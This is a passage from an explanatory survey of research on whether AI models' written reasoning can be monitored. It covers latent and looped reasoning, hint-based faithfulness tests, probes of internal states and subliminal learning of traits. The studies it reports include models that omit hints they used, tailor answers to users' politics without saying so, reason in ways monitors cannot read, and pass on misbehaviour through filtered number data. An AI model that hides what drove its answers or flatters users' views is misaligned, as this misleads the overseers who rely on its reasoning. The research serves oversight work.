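Gemma 3-4B has 34 layers and 2,560 numbers per state. If we treat all its layers as ordinary attention layers, a text of 100,000 tokens gives

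34 × (4 × 12 + 17 + 17) = 2,788

The depth is 2,550 for a text of 1,000 tokens, and making the text a hundred times longer adds only about 9%, so a few hundred filler tokens hardly change it. Redwood finds that no open-weight model with written reasoning has a depth above 17,000, and that depth has not grown much in recent years. Developers have instead increased the number of steps by having models write more.

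Two design changes would raise opaque depth much faster. One is to run the same layers several times before producing each token, as a looped transformer does, which multiplies the depth by the number of loops. Two passes through 60 layers are about as deep as one pass through 120, so a model with few loops resembles an ordinary large model, but a developer can keep adding loops. The other is to feed vectors back into the model instead of tokens. If Gemma 3-4B fed back 1,000 vectors in a row, its opaque depth would be about 2.8 million.

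The measure depends on what counts as interpretable. Redwood counts tokens as interpretable if their meanings come from training on human text or similar material, even if later training makes the text hard to follow. It doesn't count vectors, newly invented tokens, or sums of several tokens' embeddings. This rule would exclude the merged vectors of *Multiplex Thinking*. A low depth therefore limits how long a model can reason without producing tokens, but readers may still not understand them.

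A high depth also doesn't always mean more hidden reasoning. Redwood attributes the high depth it calculates for DeepSeek-V4-Pro to a flaw in its own definition of depth, since long chains of steps in that model do very little work. Depth is the maximum number of consecutive steps a model can take, and a model may take far fewer or use them badly. The measure's main advantage is that anyone who knows a model's design can calculate it before training.

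### Recent models do more without writing

A model's unwritten reasoning can also improve without a change in depth. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models reason better without written steps if their base model, the version produced by the first stage of training, has a lower perplexity. Some changes in architecture also help. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, by the LessWrong writer draganover (2026), collects further evidence for a strong link with perplexity.

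This link is plausible because much human text gives results without the working. A textbook may print "the answer is 42" straight after a problem, and a model can predict "42" reliably only if it has memorised the answer or can compute it before writing anything. If that is the reason, unwritten reasoning will improve as a by-product of training models to predict text better.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before their release, measured this ability in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026). The institute gave models mathematics problems and didn't let them write out any working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that take strong competition students about 40 minutes, according to the Chinese technology news site 凤凰网科技, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). The best model tested before it managed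 only problems that take such students about 6 minutes.

Both times are estimates of how hard the problems are for people. Astra may have used memorised patterns, or parallel methods like those Haiku uses to add, rather than silently going through 40 minutes' worth of a student's reasoning. Even so, the increase is large, and a student would normally need paper to solve these problems.

The cause of the gain is uncertain. draganover mentions reports that Astra is a looped transformer, which would make it deeper than its number of separate layers suggests. Better text prediction could also explain some of the gain, and the test result alone isn't enough to separate the two explanations.

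### Feeding back vectors instead of words

Coconut, the modified GPT-2 that feeds its final state back in as input, is an example of reasoning in vectors. In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) trained it on problems with written solutions, gradually replacing the written steps with vectors, beginning with the first step. By the end of training, the model produced a series of vectors and then wrote its answer.

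On school mathematics problems, Coconut got 34% right, compared with 43% for a version that wrote out its reasoning and 17% for one that answered at once. On logic puzzles that require finding a path through a network of invented categories, Coconut got 97% right, compared with 78% for the version that wrote out its reasoning. So the vectors can partly replace written steps, and on some problems they lead to more correct answers.

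The researchers examined the vectors by scoring possible next tokens as if each vector were about to produce one. In one problem, a man runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, for a total of 540 metres. The leading candidates for the first vector included "180" (3 × 60) and "9" (3 × 3), the first steps of two different routes to the answer. A written solution would have had to start with one of them. On the logic puzzles, too, the model's early vectors seemed to keep several paths open, and later ones narrowed them down.

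Reading a number from a vector doesn't show that the model uses it, and the evidence on whether it does is mixed. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) reports that disturbing Coconut's vectors had little effect on its answers, and that models trained this way tended to rely on shortcuts in the data. The vectors may therefore serve partly as extra positions for computation, much like Pfau and colleagues' dots.

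Looped models have been harder to read. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, applied the logit lens and a variant of it to Huginn-3.5B, an open model that runs a block of layers repeatedly. On arithmetic problems, they found little evidence that intermediate results appeared in a sensible order from one loop to the next. What they could read changed abruptly between layers within the loop and depended on which lens they used. The model may not reason step by step, or lenses built for ordinary transformers may not suit it.

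There is reason to expect more training to make such vectors less readable. In an ordinary model, choosing a token interrupts the gradient, so training can't make small adjustments to a written word to suit the next forward pass. The gradient does pass through a fed-back vector, so training can adjust its thousands of numbers to make them more useful to the layers that receive them. Redwood Research warns that these changes needn't correspond to anything a person would understand. Coconut's readable "180" comes from a small model that had first learned from written solutions, so it is weak evidence about a large model trained mainly on whether its final answers are right.

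## Is written reasoning a record of how the answer was reached?

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text becomes input to everything they compute next. Levy and colleagues argue that the reasoning tokens are the working state of a computation rather than an explanation of it. A state must contain the information required for the next step, but it doesn't have to show how the earlier steps went, and different computations can arrive at the same state.

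They illustrate this with the Catalan numbers, which answer various counting questions, such as how many ways there are to arrange five pairs of brackets correctly (42). The sequence begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. Suppose a program computes one number at a time and adds it to a list, which is its only input for the next step. To get 42, it multiplies each number on the list by the one in the same place on the reversed list, and adds the products:

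1×14 + 1×5 + 2×2 + 5×1 + 14×1 = 42

The program needs 1, 1, 2, 5 and 14 to compute 42, but the list doesn't show the multiplying or adding. A different program could produce the same list by starting at 1 and multiplying the latest number by 1, 2, 2.5, 2.8 and 3 in turn, which is also a correct way to compute the sequence.

The list may not even show every intermediate result. Levy and colleagues imagine a program that calculates two numbers at a time and writes down only the second, which would leave 1, 5, 42. Another of their programs subtracts 10 from every number it reads and adds 10 to every number it writes. It writes 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52, then subtracts 10 from the last entry to give the right answer. The program works just as well with these numbers, but they would mislead anyone who took them for the actual intermediate results. Levy and colleagues suggest that a model's phrase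 "I need to reconsider this approach" might similarly be a code for something else.

### How far the argument goes

The example proves that text can drive a computation without describing it, but not that a model's text fails to describe its computation. The ordinary list of Catalan numbers is a true but incomplete record of intermediate results.

One reason to expect models to resemble the ordinary program more than the shifted one is that they first learn to predict text that people wrote, which is easier if they use words in roughly the sense people do. In a passage that Redwood Research quotes, Brown-Cohen and colleagues give this as the main reason people can read a model's reasoning at all. Levy and colleagues allow for a private code, but add that an elaborate one would go against the patterns in the training text or take extra computation.

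This answers the shifted-numbers objection well, but it does less to show that the text is complete or correct. People leave out steps when they write, so a model that imitates them will too. When Claude 3.5 Haiku explained how it had added 36 and 59, it presumably meant "carry the 1" in the normal sense, but the attribution graph showed no carrying.

Later training can also weaken the reply. If developers reward only the final answer, the reward doesn't require the text to keep its usual meaning. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore add the condition that other incentives must be fairly weak, and Redwood Research accepts that some ordinary training methods could make the text illegible in practice. Levy and colleagues see a basic conflict, because the notes that best help the next step may not best inform a reader.

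### Omission, irrelevance and falsehood

Researchers use "unfaithful" for several failures. A text may omit something that influenced the answer, such as a suggestion from the user. The model might have given the same answer whatever the text said. Or the text may be false, like Haiku's account of carrying the 1.

A text can have one of these faults without the others. The list of Catalan numbers omits all the arithmetic but contains nothing false. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, gives an invented example of the opposite case. A model is given the clue "answer is 7 + 8 * 2". It writes that it saw in a dream that it should multiply 8 by 2, then adds 7 and answers 23. The claim about the dream is false, but the text shows the arithmetic that led to the answer.

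These differences matter because many people already rely on such texts. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used written reasoning also treated it as a way to interpret the model. Among papers on medical AI, 16 of 42 did so.

### Planting a hint

The usual test for omission is to plant a hint in a question. Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced it in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They added hints favouring a particular answer to prompts, such as a suggestion from a supposed expert or worked examples whose answers followed a positional pattern. The hints changed the models' answers, but the written reasoning didn't mention them.

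The LessWrong post *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* explains that if a question affected the answer only through the written reasoning, similar reasoning should lead to similar answers. Here the answers changed with the planted feature although none of the written reasoning mentioned it, so the feature must have influenced them in a way the reasoning doesn't report. The result doesn't show how much the written reasoning also contributed.

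Chen, Benton and colleagues ran the best-known version of the test in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), using six kinds of hint. As Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged only 25% of the hints that changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 39%. When training rewarded models for exploiting hints, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

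Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, with 498 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong answer. In 10,276 cases the model switched to the hinted answer. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, then judged whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint and depended on it. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's size explained very little of the variation. The type of hint also mattered:

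| What the hint claimed | Share of changed answers whose reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata lists this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| This answer comes from unauthorised access to the answer key | 79.4% |

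For DeepSeek-R1, Young's figure was 74.8%, nearly twice Chen and colleagues' 39%. Young's hints were more explicit, the model may have changed, and the judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement. The choice of judge alone makes a large difference. A second method, which searched for key phrases and sent unclear cases to three other models, gave an average of 82.6% instead of 69.7%, and 98.9% instead of 68.3% for Qwen3.5-27B. So a rate such as 25% or 39% describes one combination of hints, model and judge, and isn't a general measure of how much models leave out.

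A reader who sees only the final answer learns much less. A simple keyword search found references to the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0%. Young interprets this gap as models suppressing what they have recognised, but the answers may omit the hint because they are brief.

### Newer models and correct hints

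Anthropic has written in several newer Claude models' system cards, which describe their testing, that these models no longer follow hints often enough for the test to be useful. The post *hint based cot faithfulness evals still mostly work on* (2026) disputes this. It reports results for thirty models, including Claude Fable 5 and the GPT-5.6 family, tested with automated research software. All of them still followed some hints. The GPT-5.6 models followed wrong hints fairly often but rarely mentioned them. However, most of the newer models show only a summary of their reasoning, which may have omitted such mentions.

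All thirty models acknowledged wrong hints more often than correct ones, perhaps because they could have reached the correct answer without the hint. The median gap was 34 percentage points. It fell to 19 when the author removed questions that the model sometimes got right without a hint, so independent solutions explain part of the gap but probably not all of it. The post's figures for DeepSeek-R1 also differ from those of Chen and colleagues, and the choice of judge again seems to explain part of the difference. When an older Claude model judged the same texts, the result was close to theirs.

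A model's failure to mention a hint is harder to interpret when its answer stays the same. *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity* reports that the answer is unchanged in 67% to 76% of cases, and that many models fail to mention the hint in these cases too. The paper counts these omissions against the models, whereas earlier work treated such cases as faithful. Both choices seem too simple, since the hint may have had no effect, or it may have made the model less confident without changing its answer.

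*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that when a hint changes a model's answer but goes unmentioned, the written reasoning may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. The model might follow several lines of reasoning at once and write down one that doesn't involve the hint, or it might use the hint but have too little space to mention it. As evidence, the paper reports that over repeated attempts, the chance of at least one mention rises sharply when the hint is a professor's suggestion, but hardly at all when it is in metadata. It argues that the two chances would rise more similarly if mentions were random.

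But different starting rates could produce the same pattern. If a model mentions a hint in 10% of attempts, the chance of at least one mention in 16 attempts is 81%. At 1% per attempt, it is 15%. The paper's automated judge also detected mentions poorly, with 36% precision and 31% recall. The distinction between incomplete and false text still holds, but incomplete text can omit the information a reader is looking for.

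### Adapting an answer to the user

Written reasoning can mention a cue without saying that it affected the answer. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, therefore checked whether the reasoning stated a decision to tailor the answer. In one scenario, about a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, the model also received material suggesting that the user was liberal or conservative. The material was either a plain summary or raw text such as emails, and it appeared in either the user's message or the output of a software tool.

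Gema and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models. In all of them, the reasoning stated the decision less often when the material came from a tool than when the user supplied it, and less often when the model had to infer the preference. The difference in rates between user-supplied and tool-supplied material ranged from 8 percentage points in GLM 5.2 to 77 in OLMo 3.1-32B. The models could read the cues, since each of the 11 asked which side the material suggested was right more than 80% of the time.

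A low rate of disclosure matters less if a model rarely adapts its answers at all, so they also calculated

unstated adaptation = share of answers that follow the cue × (1 − share of those that state the decision)

If half the answers follow the cue and 60% of those state the decision, the rate of unstated adaptation is 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%. On this measure too, all 15 models did worse when the cue was in tool output than when it was in the user's message, by 3 to 21 percentage points. Instructing the models to attribute information to its source narrowed this gap in seven models and widened it in four. In four of the seven models where the gap narrowed, it did so mainly because unstated adaptation became more common when the cue was in the user's message.

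Some of these answers may not have involved a decision that the text could have reported. What a model has read about the user might slightly shift its emphasis at many points. The text would then omit an influence on the answer, but not a separate step in reaching it.

### Changing the text

Researchers change the written steps to find out whether they affect the answer, which hint tests don't show. In the Catalan example, suppose somebody replaces 14 with 15 before a program computes the last number. The program that adds products will write 44, the one that multiplies by 3 will write 45, and one that has memorised the sequence will still write 42. An edit can therefore distinguish between computations that otherwise produce identical text.

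Lanham, Chen and colleagues applied this idea to Claude models in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). They cut the reasoning short, added mistakes to it or paraphrased it, and checked whether the answer changed. How much the answer depended on the written reasoning varied a lot between tasks.

Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, measured this dependence step by step in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They corrupted one step, for example by introducing an arithmetic error, and removed everything after it. They then compared the model's margin (the logit of the right answer minus that of the best wrong one) with and without the damage:

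loss = (original margin − margin after damage) / |original margin| × 100%

If the margin falls from 4 to 1, the loss is 75%. A loss near zero means the damage made little difference, and a negative loss means the margin in favor of the right answer grew.

On school mathematics problems, damaging the written reasoning reduced the margins of Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B by more than 96% on average. On a set of logic puzzles, it reduced Llama's margin by 84% but DeepSeek's by only 21%. Gemma-2-9B got 99% of those puzzles right, but damaging its reasoning increased its margin by 52.5%, the opposite of what a reader would expect. Gemma's reasoning on the puzzles affected its confidence but was not driving it towards the right answer.

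Damage usually had its greatest effect 70% to 85% of the way through the text, such as at step five of six in the mathematics problems. Ye and colleagues conclude that the remaining steps contribute little. This is hard to judge because they removed everything after the damaged step, so the error was always the last thing the model read. Damaging an earlier step also meant removing more of the solution. The results show that these models use the text for some tasks, but they don't cleanly measure what each step contributes to an intact solution.

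An edit can also show that the text affects the answer without showing that the model reads it as people do. Corrupting an entry in the shifted list 11, 11, 12, 15, 24 would spoil the program's answer too. Levy and colleagues cite studies in which models trained to write irrelevant reasoning still gave accurate answers, so the text isn't always useful because of its ordinary meaning.

### When the answer becomes readable

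A third approach compares the text with the model's internal states during reasoning. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) did this with DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. They cut the reasoning at many points and tried to predict the model's final answer from each cut in three ways. A probe read the internal states up to that point, a prompt forced the model to answer immediately, and another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text and reported which answer, if any, the reasoning model had settled on.

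On MMLU, a set of fairly easy questions that mostly test recall, the probe and the forced answer were often correct near the start, long before Gemini could identify an answer in the text. On a question about the meaning of the term "New World Order", the probe gave the eventual answer a probability above 90% as soon as DeepSeek-R1 had processed the question. The model then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. Boppana and colleagues call this "performative" reasoning.

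On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods began near chance and improved together. The researchers compared how fast the probe's accuracy and Gemini's rose over the course of the text. For DeepSeek-R1, the two rates differed by 0.417 on MMLU but only 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. The contrast between benchmarks was smaller for GPT-OSS-120B, with differences of 0.435 on MMLU and 0.227 on GPQA-Diamond.

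Whether a question is easy depends on the model. For a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, the probe's accuracy started near chance even on MMLU and improved sharply only in the second half of the text.

Some of the wording also seemed to reflect real uncertainty. Phrases marking a reconsideration, a sudden realisation or a change of direction appeared in 4.5% of steps when the probe's confidence was low at some point, and in 2.0% when it stayed above 90% throughout. In one case, DeepSeek-R1 wrote at step 38 that the question, which was about Python, specified Python 3. The answer in the text and the probe's prediction then both switched to another option. But across all the texts, such phrases didn't consistently come before or after a change in the probe's prediction.

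In *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026) report a looser correspondence between a model's words and its internal states. They asked Qwen3-14B to imagine the scene described in a caption. As its text moved from general remarks to that scene, its internal states grew more similar to an image model's representation of the matching picture.

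"Performative" is a strong word for what the probe shows. A person who is 90% sure of an answer may still have good reason to check the other options, and sometimes checking will change the answer. Stopping DeepSeek-R1 when the probe reached 95% confidence on MMLU saved 68% of the tokens and kept 97% of its accuracy, so the extra text made little difference on most questions, but stopping early made a few answers worse. The comparison also put Gemini at a disadvantage, because it was instructed to give no answer unless the text supported one. That probably widened the gap at the start, but it doesn't explain why the gap was so much larger on easy questions.

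### A decision or the next word?

Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) raise a more basic objection in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*. Just before a model writes "B", its internal state must contain whatever it needs to write "B". If B is also the final answer, a probe for the answer may succeed by detecting the next word, even if the model hasn't settled on an answer.

To separate the two, they gave models artificial puzzles with several possible answers and looked for points where the text was about to name a wrong candidate and had not yet mentioned the right one. They trained two probes on the same internal states, one to identify the next candidate named and the other to identify the final answer. The table shows each probe's accuracy, with the chance level in brackets.

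| Model | Next candidate | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.966 (0.234) | 0.221 (0.186) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.867 (0.244) | 0.240 (0.192) |

The upcoming name was clearly readable from the states, but the probe could hardly detect the final answer. In Qwen's conclusions, the probe could not read the final answer 16 tokens before the model first wrote it. Its accuracy reached 0.393 at four tokens before and 0.857 at one token before. The probe wasn't simply too weak, because it detected an artificial signal for the right answer that the researchers added to Qwen's states, even at a tenth of full strength. The model might still encode its answer in a form that the probe misses.

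Their own follow-up gave the opposite result. They tested Qwen3-8B on MMLU with a probe that, like Boppana and colleagues', could use the whole text so far. They again looked at places where the option about to appear was not the final answer. This time the probe beat a simple baseline by 63 percentage points when predicting the final answer, but by only 23 when predicting the next option. Even before the text had referred to any option, the probe beat the baseline by 40 points on the final answer. On questions the model got wrong, the probe usually predicted the model's wrong answer and not the correct one, so it was tracking the model's choice.

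The two experiments differ in the model, task, type of probe and places examined. Han and colleagues tried to find out which difference mattered but couldn't, because some of the probes failed to train. They conclude that anyone who reports an early answer should also check whether the probe is reading the next word.

*Reasoning Theater* holds up fairly well against this objection. The most similar follow-up study also found that the final answer could be read early, and the forced answers, which don't rely on a probe, came early too. But an early readable answer doesn't show when the answer was fixed, or that later steps couldn't change it. To settle that, researchers would have to alter the supposed decision and see whether the final answer changed. Han and colleagues tried this, but the answer changed in none of 400 cases, even when they intervened just as the model was about to write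 it. Their method was therefore not working, and the result isn't evidence either way.

### When the steps have to be written

Written steps do a great deal of work on some tasks. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, compared the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B with and without them on 25 tasks:

| Task | With written steps | Answer only |
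|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 85% | 9% |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 66% | 0% |
| Tracking five swapped objects | 58% | 16% |
| Judging statements about sport | 79% | 74% |
| Recommending a film | 53% | 63% |
| Average of all 25 tasks | 69% | 46% |

The filler experiments showed that extra tokens can help even when they are meaningless, so better answers don't prove that the content of the steps matters. For school mathematics, though, Ye and colleagues' edits provide evidence that it does, because a single wrong step removed nearly all of the same model's gain.

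A language model may write more reasoning than it needs to reach an answer. Mehrafarin and Konstas raised Llama's average accuracy to 85% by turning one internal state in a particular direction before the model began to answer. The model then wrote about 19 tokens per question instead of 197. But they derived a separate direction for each question from a finished piece of reasoning, using the correct answer to select the useful states, so the direction may have contained part of the answer. Because an average direction for each task gave no improvement, the experiment doesn't show that the model could have found the shorter method by itself.

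If a model can't solve a problem without writing, the text should reveal something about how it reached the answer. METR tested this with a harder version of the hint experiment. It used mathematics problems that the models had failed in all ten attempts, and asked for a whole number instead of a multiple-choice answer to prevent lucky guesses. It then gave the models one of 131 clues. One clue was a note in a program's records that gave the answer as 4,002 plus the length of a Latin phrase. The phrase has 54 characters, so the answer is 4,056.

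METR also measured how well each model could work out the clues without writing anything. The three simple hints it copied from Anthropic's earlier tests were trivial for every model. This may explain many of the cases in hint studies where a model doesn't mention the hint, since it doesn't need to write anything to understand "the answer is A".

The results were very different for clues that the models could use only by reasoning in writing. In 21,272 such runs with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3-235B, METR found only three in which the text plausibly omitted both the main steps and any mention of the clue. This standard is looser than in most hint studies, and the invented text about the dream would meet it. When METR applied a stricter standard that required the text to acknowledge the clue, the models often failed, even on complex clues. So the texts reliably showed the working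 but not where the information came from.

The written reasoning was usually enough for a monitor to detect that a clue had been used. OpenAI's o3, which saw the problem and the reasoning but not the clue, detected 99.3% of the runs that used one. It did about as well on clues that could be used without written reasoning, presumably because reasoning that reaches the answer to a very hard problem without solving it looks suspicious. It raised a false alarm in 3.8% of runs that didn't use a clue. If only one run in 1,000 used a clue, there would be about 38 false alarms for each real case.

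Monitoring worked much less well in Gema and colleagues' experiment on users' preferences. Their main monitor should have scored an answer that followed the user's preference higher than one that didn't, but it did so only 71% to 73% of the time, where chance is 50%. Access to the reasoning raised this by one or two points when the preference was in the user's message, and made no clear difference when the preference came from a tool. A model can lean towards a user's politics without working anything out in writing, so the written reasoning contains less evidence of it.

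METR's prompts pushed the models to use the clues, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet otherwise ignored many of them more than 85% of the time. This may have made the reasoning more open than usual. The result also applies only to steps that a model can't do without writing them out. GPT-6 Astra can already solve much harder mathematics problems without written reasoning than earlier models could, so models may no longer need to write out the steps for clues that required it in 2025.

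## Do a model's words carry traces of its internals that readers cannot see?

Written reasoning can leave out much of what shaped an answer. A model's text can also contain information about the model that isn't part of the text's meaning. The clearest evidence is subliminal learning, an effect that Cloud, Le and colleagues described in 2025.

### A preference passed on in numbers

The experiment uses two copies of one model. The first copy, the teacher, gets a system message telling it to love owls and a request to continue a list of numbers. In one example from *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026), the teacher continues the list 192, 437, 362, 144, 711 with 654, 823, 571, 298, 436. The researchers discard any reply that contains anything except numbers. They then fine-tune the second copy, the student, by training it further on thousands of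 the remaining replies. The student never receives the message about owls, but it often becomes more likely to answer "owl" when asked for its favourite animal.

Cloud and colleagues found the effect in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models. It also occurred when the teacher wrote code or reasoning instead of numbers, and when the trait was a tendency to misbehave instead of a love of owls. OpenAI no longer offers the fine-tuning service that Cloud's team used. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) therefore repeated the work on open models, with 10,000 sequences per student. It compared each student with a control trained on numbers from a teacher that had no special message.

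In one of the largest effects, the Qwen2.5-7B student of a teacher with a preference for Donald Trump named him in about 78% of its answers, compared with about 0.06% for the control. Gemma3-4B showed a smaller effect than Qwen, and Ministral-8B showed almost none. Qwen students whose teachers favored elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often than the control did. Chess moves also transmitted preferences, but generally less strongly than numbers.

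The traces are very hard to see in the numbers. The researchers trained a simple classifier to distinguish number sequences written by a teacher with a preference from those written by the control teacher. Given one sequence from each, it would pick the one from the teacher with the preference only about 53% of the time, where chance is 50%. A single sequence seems to reveal very little, and the student has to pick up the preference from thousands of them.

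### Why the starting model matters

Cloud and colleagues also gave a mathematical argument about a teacher whose parameters have changed slightly. Suppose a model has two parameters, p and q, both initially zero. Its preference for owls is 2p + q, and its output on a number task is p − q. A small training step that increases the preference for owls moves the teacher to (0.2, 0.1). As a side effect, its output on the number task rises from 0 to 0.1.

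A student that also starts at (0, 0) learns to output 0.1 on the number task. Gradient descent moves p and q by equal amounts in opposite directions, to (0.05, −0.05). The student's liking for owls is then 2 × 0.05 − 0.05 = 0.05, although nothing in its training was about owls.

This holds for any weights. Let o be the weights in the owl score, (2, 1), and a the weights in the number task, (1, −1). The teacher moves along o, so its number output changes in proportion to a · o. The student moves along a in proportion to that change, so its liking for owls changes in proportion to (a · o)², which can't be negative. The change can be negative if the student has a different internal structure. For example, if its liking for owls were p + 2q, the same training would lower that liking by 0.05.

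The argument covers only one small training step and doesn't determine how large the effect will be. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) tested the effect over a full training run, using a small network with ten outputs for handwritten digits and three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learned to recognise digits. The student started from the same parameters and learned only to match the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise. It then classified 55% of real digits correctly on average, where chance is 10%.

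The student's training pushed it slightly towards better digit recognition on 78% of the steps. The average cosine similarity between the training direction and the direction of better digit recognition was below 0.01, where 0 means a right angle and 1 means the same direction. When the researchers removed the small component that pointed towards better digit recognition, accuracy fell to 10%, but the student matched the extra outputs just as well.

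In most of the number experiments, the teacher has the same parameters as the student and differs only in its system message. The argument doesn't apply directly to that case, so researchers have looked for other explanations.

### Does "owl" pull certain numbers up with it?

Zur, Ying and colleagues proposed a mechanism called token entanglement in 2025. It is based on the softmax bottleneck, which prevents a model from changing all its logits independently. In the four-word example, moving the state from (1, 0.5) to (1.5, 0.5) raises the logit of "cat" by 1, but also raises "dog" by 0.75 and lowers "car" by 0.5. In a real vocabulary, two tokens with unrelated meanings can be linked in the same way. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, give the example of "owl" and "087".

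On this account, the message about owls raises the score of "owl", and the score of "087" rises with it, so the teacher writes "087" slightly more often. Training the student on the teacher's numbers then raises its score for "087", and its score for "owl" rises too.

Later tests suggest that entanglement is at most part of the explanation. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) report in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that the effect persisted when Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues removed entangled tokens from the training data. Schrodi and colleagues instead traced the effect to the few positions where teachers with different preferences would have written different tokens. Blank and colleagues add that entanglement doesn't explain why the preference fits the question. A cat-loving student never names the cat as its *least* favourite animal, though it might if training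 had simply made the word "cat" more likely.

In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) compared several explanations on Qwen2.5-7B. They gave teachers 30 preferences in each of four categories, such as colours and cities, and measured how much each student's training raised the probability of each of the 30 answers. Measures based on entanglement correlated weakly with these changes, between −0.13 and 0.44 depending on the setting. A measure based on how the teacher's message shifts the teacher's internal states had correlations of 0.35 to 0.81.

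Entanglement did somewhat better when the teacher's outputs were single tokens instead of numbers. In Qwen2.5, even a two-digit number takes two tokens, so the model has no single token like "087" whose probability "owl" could raise. Entanglement may therefore matter more in models with other tokenizers. The comparison is also only correlational.

The same study found that the transmitted preference is often imprecise. In 75% of the cases examined, some other answer gained more than the teacher's favourite. Numbers from a teacher that preferred vermilion raised the log-probability of "red" by 10.89 but of "vermilion" by only 0.16. Someone inferring the teacher's favourite from the student's answers would probably guess the wrong colour.

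### The message as a vector

The more successful measure fits an account by Blank and colleagues, in which the system message acts much like a fixed vector added to the teacher's internal states. They estimated this vector by averaging the difference between the teacher's states with and without the message. Fine-tuning on the numbers shifted the student's states in a similar direction.

They tested this by intervening on both models. When they removed the vector from the teacher's states but left the message in place, the teacher's numbers transmitted almost nothing. When they reversed the student's shift along its own vector, more than half of the acquired preference disappeared. The vector therefore accounts for much of the effect but, as they acknowledge, not all of it.

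This account helps predict which preferences will transfer. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, adding the vector directly to Qwen's states didn't make it favour the animal, and the students didn't acquire those preferences either.

It also suggests why the effect is usually weak or absent between different models. A vector for "loves cats" changes what a model writes about cats, but it also has arbitrary effects, such as changing which numbers the model picks. Filtering removes the text about cats and leaves the arbitrary effects, which differ between models. When Blank and colleagues added OLMo's vectors to OLMo's own states, OLMo got worse at predicting numbers from a Qwen teacher with the same trait. In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) report that adding random noise to the parameters strengthened the effect, which also suggests that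 the effect depends on arbitrary features of the model. They tried only one version of that test and don't consider the cause settled.

### How much the numbers retain

Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data*, gave a teacher model a known vector and trained a student model to recover it. When the student saw the teacher's full probabilities at each position, a few hundred sequences were enough to recover the vector almost exactly. When it saw only the chosen tokens, it recovered the vector clearly less well, even with tens of thousands of sequences. Randomly choosing each token adds noise, which averages out only over many examples. The result fits the earlier finding that logits retain far more of the final state than a single token does.

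The chosen tokens can still reveal a lot to someone with a copy of the model. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) searched for the system message that would make the original model most likely to produce a given set of 10,000 number sequences. In 18 of 20 attempts, the message they found named the right animal. One message described an assistant with "a profound love for cats".

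The search also worked on numbers from Llama models, even though training on those numbers had barely changed the students. So the text can retain a preference even when ordinary fine-tuning fails to transmit it. Training only the student's embedding matrix strengthened transmission, including in the Llama models.

### Near-linear structure in the logits

Another explanation extends the idea behind entanglement from single tokens to whole continuations. Golowich and colleagues describe the patterns that a model's predictions share by giving a vector φ(h) to each text so far, h, and a vector ψ(f) to each continuation, f:

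log P(f | h) ≈ φ(h) · ψ(f)

For a single next token, φ(h) is essentially the model's final internal state and ψ(f) is the token's row in W_U. The formula is only an approximation for longer continuations. If the approximation holds, a system message shifts φ(h) and so makes every continuation whose ψ(f) points in the direction of the shift more likely, whatever its subject. Training a student model on such continuations should then shift its φ(h) in the same direction, as if it had received the system message.

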